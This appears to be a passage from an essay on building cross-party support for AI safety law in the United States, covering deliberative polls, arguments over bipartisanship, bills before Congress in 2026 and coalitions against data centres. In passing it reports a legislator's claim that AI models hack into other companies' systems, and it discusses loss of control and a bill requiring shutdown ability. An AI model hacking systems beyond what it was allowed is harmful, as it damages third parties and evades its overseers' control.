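An agreement may last longer if the people who made it stop seeing each other as opponents. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups and made the groups compete. The boys raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags. Shared meals didn't help. The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start. After these tasks, the share of friends the boys chose from the opposing group rose from 6 to 36 per cent in one group and from 8 to 23 per cent in the other.

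The changes were large, but Sherif's team did not test whether they lasted beyond the camp. Sherif had abandoned a similar study the year before, when the boys refused to turn on each other. The lesson is hard to apply to AI because every boy could see the truck wasn't moving, whereas people disagree about whether AI is out of control. The goal American politicians most often share is staying ahead of China, and many treat it as a reason not to slow down.

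The political scientist James Fishkin has tried discussion instead of joint tasks. In his deliberative polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, talks in small groups with a moderator and questions experts from different sides. In 2019 more than 500 American voters did this for a long weekend in Texas. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about 80 to 40 per cent. Democrats became much less keen on some expensive social programmes. Supporters of each party also warmed to supporters of the other by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale.

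A year later, Fishkin and his colleagues found that participants were more politically engaged than a control group and had voted differently. Warmer feelings may not last as long. In a separate experiment, Erik Santoro and David Broockman arranged video calls between Democrats and Republicans. Talking about a perfect day made people like the other side more, but most of the effect had gone three months later.

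Fishkin's centre at Stanford University also held a deliberative poll on AI in 2023, working with Meta, which develops AI models. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. The forum showed that ordinary people can deliberate about AI in large numbers. It didn't cover loss of control, so it didn't show whether deliberation would bring Democrats and Republicans closer on that risk. In a useful trial, members of both parties would settle the details of a testing law and answer questions again a year later. Even if it worked, the voters who hadn't taken part would still be hearing from their own party's leaders.

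### Does AI governance need both parties?

Advocates of cross-party agreement usually argue that AI rules won't last without it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some AI rules will have to stay in force for many years.
2. During that time, power will pass from one party to the other.
3. A party that opposed a rule will repeal or weaken it when it can.
4. A rule that both parties supported will survive.
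5. So lasting AI rules need support from both parties.

The first premise is true of rules such as regular inspections. But anyone who thinks the next few years will decide whether humanity survives should care more about whether a rule works at once than whether it lasts until 2040. The second premise is close to certain in the United States, where Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 while Trump remains president.

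The third premise describes a tendency. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress was more likely to end a programme if its own party make-up had changed since the programme began. The Inflation Reduction Act, a climate and health law, passed in 2022 without a Republican vote, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of its clean-energy tax credits.

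Support from both parties improves a rule's chances of survival but doesn't guarantee it. The Senate approved the 1972 missile treaty that Stix and Maas admire by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush still withdrew from it 30 years later.

A simpler argument for working with both parties is that an AI bill may not pass otherwise. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Until 2029 Trump can also veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. This argument depends on American procedure. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass an AI law without other parties, but the next government can repeal it just as easily.

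Critics can point to contested laws that survived, such as Barack Obama's health insurance law, which passed in 2010 without a Republican vote and which a Republican Senate failed to repeal in 2017. But by then repeal would have taken insurance away from millions of people. If a testing law prevented a disaster, nobody would know that it had saved them, so its defenders would more likely be companies that had already paid to comply and wanted their rivals to do the same, and auditors who earned a living from it.

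A second objection is that waiting for agreement favours whoever gains from delay, as the tobacco companies did. This is a good reason not to wait for everyone, but a bill needs only 60 of the 100 senators. Congress can also pass a rule with an expiry date while it argues about a permanent one, and states can act in the meantime.

Others defend political conflict. Voters can't choose between parties that offer the same policy, and a compromise made in private may hide a choice about who should bear the risk. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that conflict draws ordinary people into politics, and AI would benefit from the attention, since many voters don't connect it with either party. All this is true, but the conflict need not be between Democrats and Republicans. A conflict between the public and the AI companies could make the issue just as prominent without giving one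 party's supporters a reason to doubt the danger. The parties could also agree on testing and openly disagree about taxes on automation.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress had many AI proposals before it by the end of 2026, but few had gone far. Eleven AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three most ambitious proposals would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two narrower proposals have a sponsor from each party. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored one in the Senate, and Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced the other, which would require a kill switch (Office of Rep.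 Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*).

| Bill | Democratic sponsors | Republican sponsors | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Jacobs, Beyer | Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, binding safety standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | None | Evaluation by independent organisations, no binding federal safety standards |
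| MONITOR Act | Schiff | None | Government approval before release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Blumenthal | Hawley | Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Moran | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act come close to an incompletely theorised agreement. All three support the same fairly detailed outline, but they gave different reasons in a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs said companies should not police themselves while their models hack into other companies' systems. Don Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, mentioned neither hacking nor catastrophe. She said companies should have to show that they had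 "done their homework", and that the bill would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs and Maloy both want states to be free to do more than the outline requires.

But Maloy is only one Republican. The draft would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities, and it would make developers liable for some harm that their models do to others. Republicans who like outside inspection may not accept either of these provisions. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, which may be too late for people who expect a catastrophe soon.

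The FRONTIER Act shows how a detail can unsettle an agreement. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began it together. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. When Obernolte introduced the bill in July, he said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States ahead in AI. Uniform national standards would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stricter state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. They are still talking, and he may have reasons for holding back other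 than the change on state laws. But a company that wants one set of rules for the whole country has less to gain from the new version.

Polls give legislators little guidance on whether federal law should override state AI laws. The AI Policy Institute calls overriding state laws the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16 per cent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. But a further 50 per cent chose to let states regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". Those voters could accept a federal law that replaced state rules, as Obernolte's would have done.

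Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has no Republican sponsor, and his reason for it is the one most likely to divide people. In September he wrote that he had been hearing about AI's "existential threat to humankind for years" (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). But Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. In early December the White House's SI Force gave developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A Republican who doesn't fear extinction could therefore support government approval as the president's own policy, as long as Trump doesn't attack the bill because it is Schiff's.

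### Coalitions with a common opponent

Left and right have agreed on AI policy several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden, both signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

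How long such a coalition will last depends partly on what its members would want if their opponent gave way. The senators who voted to protect state laws disagreed about what the states should do with their power. Some wanted rules on discrimination, while others wanted to protect children or country musicians. They can unite again to oppose another ban on state laws, but they can't write a federal law together. The signers of the superintelligence statement did agree on a policy, but they left open who would enforce the ban and how anyone would decide that scientists agreed, so they haven't yet had to settle the questions that divide supporters of testing.

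Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on, is the most popular of these causes. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that in June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, approved what is thought to be the first permanent ban by ballot. It also reports that local governments have passed moratoriums, and that a Gallup survey released in May found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities.

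Opponents of data centres commonly complain about energy and water use, electronic waste and noise, so their opposition is weak evidence of fear about AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, however, 57 per cent of voters preferred a local ban on data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. Only 38 per cent preferred a ban to allowing them if their AI systems had to meet safety and other standards, which were unrelated to water or electricity. Either some people do object to uncontrolled AI, or respondents tend to choose whatever sounds like a reasonable compromise.

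The institute also reports that 72 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with such standards. The only alternative offered must have been a data centre without them, because only 47 per cent of voters chose the regulated data centre when they could choose a ban instead. In spring 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center simply asked people about new data centres in their area, and 21 per cent were in favour.

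A local coalition against data centres can last without agreeing about AI, because its members only have to keep voting no. A farmer worried about his well and a socialist who dislikes technology billionaires can do that for years. They would probably disagree about the bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March, which would stop the construction of AI infrastructure until the government required reviews of AI products, but would also give the public half of the largest AI companies. The farmer might leave the coalition much sooner if the developer offered to pay for a new water supply. If the town keeps refusing, the company can build in another town and train the same model there.
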